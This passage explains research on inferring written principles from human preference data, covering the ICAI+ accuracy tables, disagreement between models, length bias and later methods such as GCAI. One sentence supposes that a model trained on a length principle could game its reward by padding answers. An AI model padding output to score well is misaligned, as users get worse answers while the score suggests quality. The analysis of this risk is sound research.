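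The method can also describe one person's preferences, though usually from little data. Findeis and colleagues made separate lists for two people who had made 9 and 12 choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. Each list improved predictions for its own user but didn't transfer well to the other. There were too few choices to set any aside for testing. A principle unrelated to a person's reasons would match at least eight of nine choices by chance about 2% of the time, so about two in 100 such principles would do so.

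### The same principles can lead to different choices

A list of principles doesn't determine what to do when they conflict. Suppose one answer is more accurate, while the other is shorter and more polite. The second answer wins two to one if every principle has one vote, but the first wins if accuracy takes priority.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much this matters using AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, a collection of conversations on values and controversial topics with people from many backgrounds. They also tested a modified method, ICAI+, which tries each principle on up to 100 pairs. It usually discards principles that are right less than 55% of the time. If a principle is right 55% to 65% of the time, the model rewrites it using examples of where it worked and where it failed.

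The table shows the share of new choices predicted correctly, averaged over the three datasets and six language models. Guessing would give 50%:

| How the system combined the principles | Original method | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| A language model read the list and chose | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate relevant principle decided | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |
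| Many decision trees together | 61.3% | 64.6% |

The principles reproduced about two thirds of the choices at best. Some of the other choices may be impossible to predict because people don't choose consistently. With the original method, majority vote got 69.5% of the training choices right but only 60.7% of the new ones, so some principles must have fitted chance patterns in the training data. ICAI+ reduced this gap.

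With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote made the same choice only 73% of the time. ICAI+ raised this to 78%. Clifford and colleagues suggest that the language model does better with poor principles because it fills the gaps with its own preferences. If so, some of its accuracy comes from those preferences, and its accuracy isn't good evidence that the principles explain people's choices.

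A decision tree would make the reasoning easy to follow, since it checks one principle at a time, but it must be large to represent a majority vote among many principles. The researchers proved that, when d is odd, a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints to reproduce a majority vote among d principles, which is 32,768 for 31 principles. A tree that checks the same 31 principles in order of priority and follows the first relevant one needs only 63. Small trees therefore tend to base the choice on a few principles, even when combining many weak reasons would predict it better.

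Models also interpret individual principles differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured only about 72% of the time. A single model agreed with itself about 80% of the time when asked again, so much of the disagreement is inconsistency within a model, and the rest comes from differences between models. ICAI+ didn't significantly improve agreement between models. The wording of rules causes similar disagreements elsewhere, but here it also limits what a person can learn from the list, because they may understand a principle differently from the model whose predictions made it look accurate.

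### Why predicting a choice is not the same as explaining it

Answer length is a good example of a principle that predicts choices without necessarily being anyone's reason. Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini test possible biases on about 13,000 choices. The table shows how often each principle was right on the pairs to which it applied:

| Choose the answer that… | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
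|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 52.2% | 57.1% | 57.7% |
| is more concise and structured | 47.4% | 42.9% | 42.7% |
| contains redundant information | 44.7% | 39.7% | 35.1% |
| is overly general and vague | 30.4% | 26.8% | 26.1% |

On Chatbot Arena and PRISM, people chose the "overly lengthy" answer more often than not, but they usually rejected answers that were redundant or vague. Few people would say they chose an answer because it was too long. They may have wanted more information, which tends to make answers longer. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the model marked redundancy as relevant in only 3% to 13% of the pairs.

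Suppose people always choose the more informative answer, and the longer answer is more informative in 58% of pairs. The principle "choose the longer answer" would then predict their choices 58% of the time, even though nobody cared about length. "Choose the more informative answer" would predict every choice, but the system can select it only if the model proposes it. A model trained on the length principle could score well by padding its answers, which these people would dislike.

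The method's ranking can make this worse because it favours principles that apply to many pairs. On PRISM, the principle about numbered lists was right 71.6% of the time, compared with 57.7% for the one about excessive length. But the numbered-list principle applied to only 17.7% of the pairs, while the length principle applied to 96.9%. The length principle would therefore rank higher, with about 1,120 more correct predictions than incorrect ones, compared with about 570 for numbered lists.

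Chance also affects which principles make the list. Three of the six lists generated from AlpacaEval's original choices included principles favouring verbose or redundant answers, although favouring excessive length matched those choices only 52.2% of the time on the full dataset. Each list was based on 65 pairs, and in a sample of that size, a principle with a true accuracy of 52% would appear at least 60% accurate about one time in nine.

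The choice of data can create the same problem. PRISM had reported that people born in one region liked the model Mistral-7b more than other people did. To find out why, Findeis and colleagues inferred principles from 30 pairs in which these people had preferred Mistral's answer. The principles often favoured concise answers. But Mistral wrote the preferred answer in every pair, so anything typical of its style would have predicted the choices, and the group may have liked something other than brevity.

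Findeis and colleagues state that their principles can't be shown to be the reasons people had for their choices, and that several lists of principles may fit the data equally well. The principles can still be useful as a warning that a model trained on these choices could learn to write long answers whether or not anyone wanted them.

### Looking for the reasons themselves

Later methods try to find better candidates or get closer to people's actual reasons. In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) note that a choice between two answers often depends on several criteria. They use debates between simulated personas to produce several competing explanations for each choice instead of one. This could add the person's actual reason to the candidates, but the explanations are still guesses about what a real person thought.

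In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) find candidates with a sparse autoencoder instead of asking a language model to explain each choice. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks down the numerical representation of a text into features, only a few of which are active at once. The system selects features that predict people's choices and describes them in words. According to an earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, 5 to 10 concepts, such as answering in several paragraphs with headers, account for much of the preference signal in each dataset.

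Movva and colleagues also distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that people express in it. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, the choices can't show whether people value politeness. A principle that matters a great deal to people may therefore be missing from the list.

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes GCAI, a method that bases principles on people's reasons and values as well as their choices. In a survey, people overwhelmingly preferred its principles to those from Inverse Constitutional AI. Models trained on each set of principles performed about equally well on benchmarks, but the GCAI model put more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination.

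People may prefer a list of principles without recognising it as the reason for their own choices. For example, someone may approve of a principle about honesty but have chosen an answer because it was easier to read. Findeis et al. and Clifford et al. worked from existing records of choices, and neither group reports asking the original raters whether the principles matched their reasons.

Asking people why they chose something would help, but they can be mistaken, so a new choice can provide separate evidence. To find out whether someone wants length or information, a system could offer a short answer full of useful detail and a long one that repeats itself. The rules "choose the longer answer" and "choose the more informative answer" predict different choices here, just as asking whether 32 fits the rule separates "powers of two" from "powers of two except 32".
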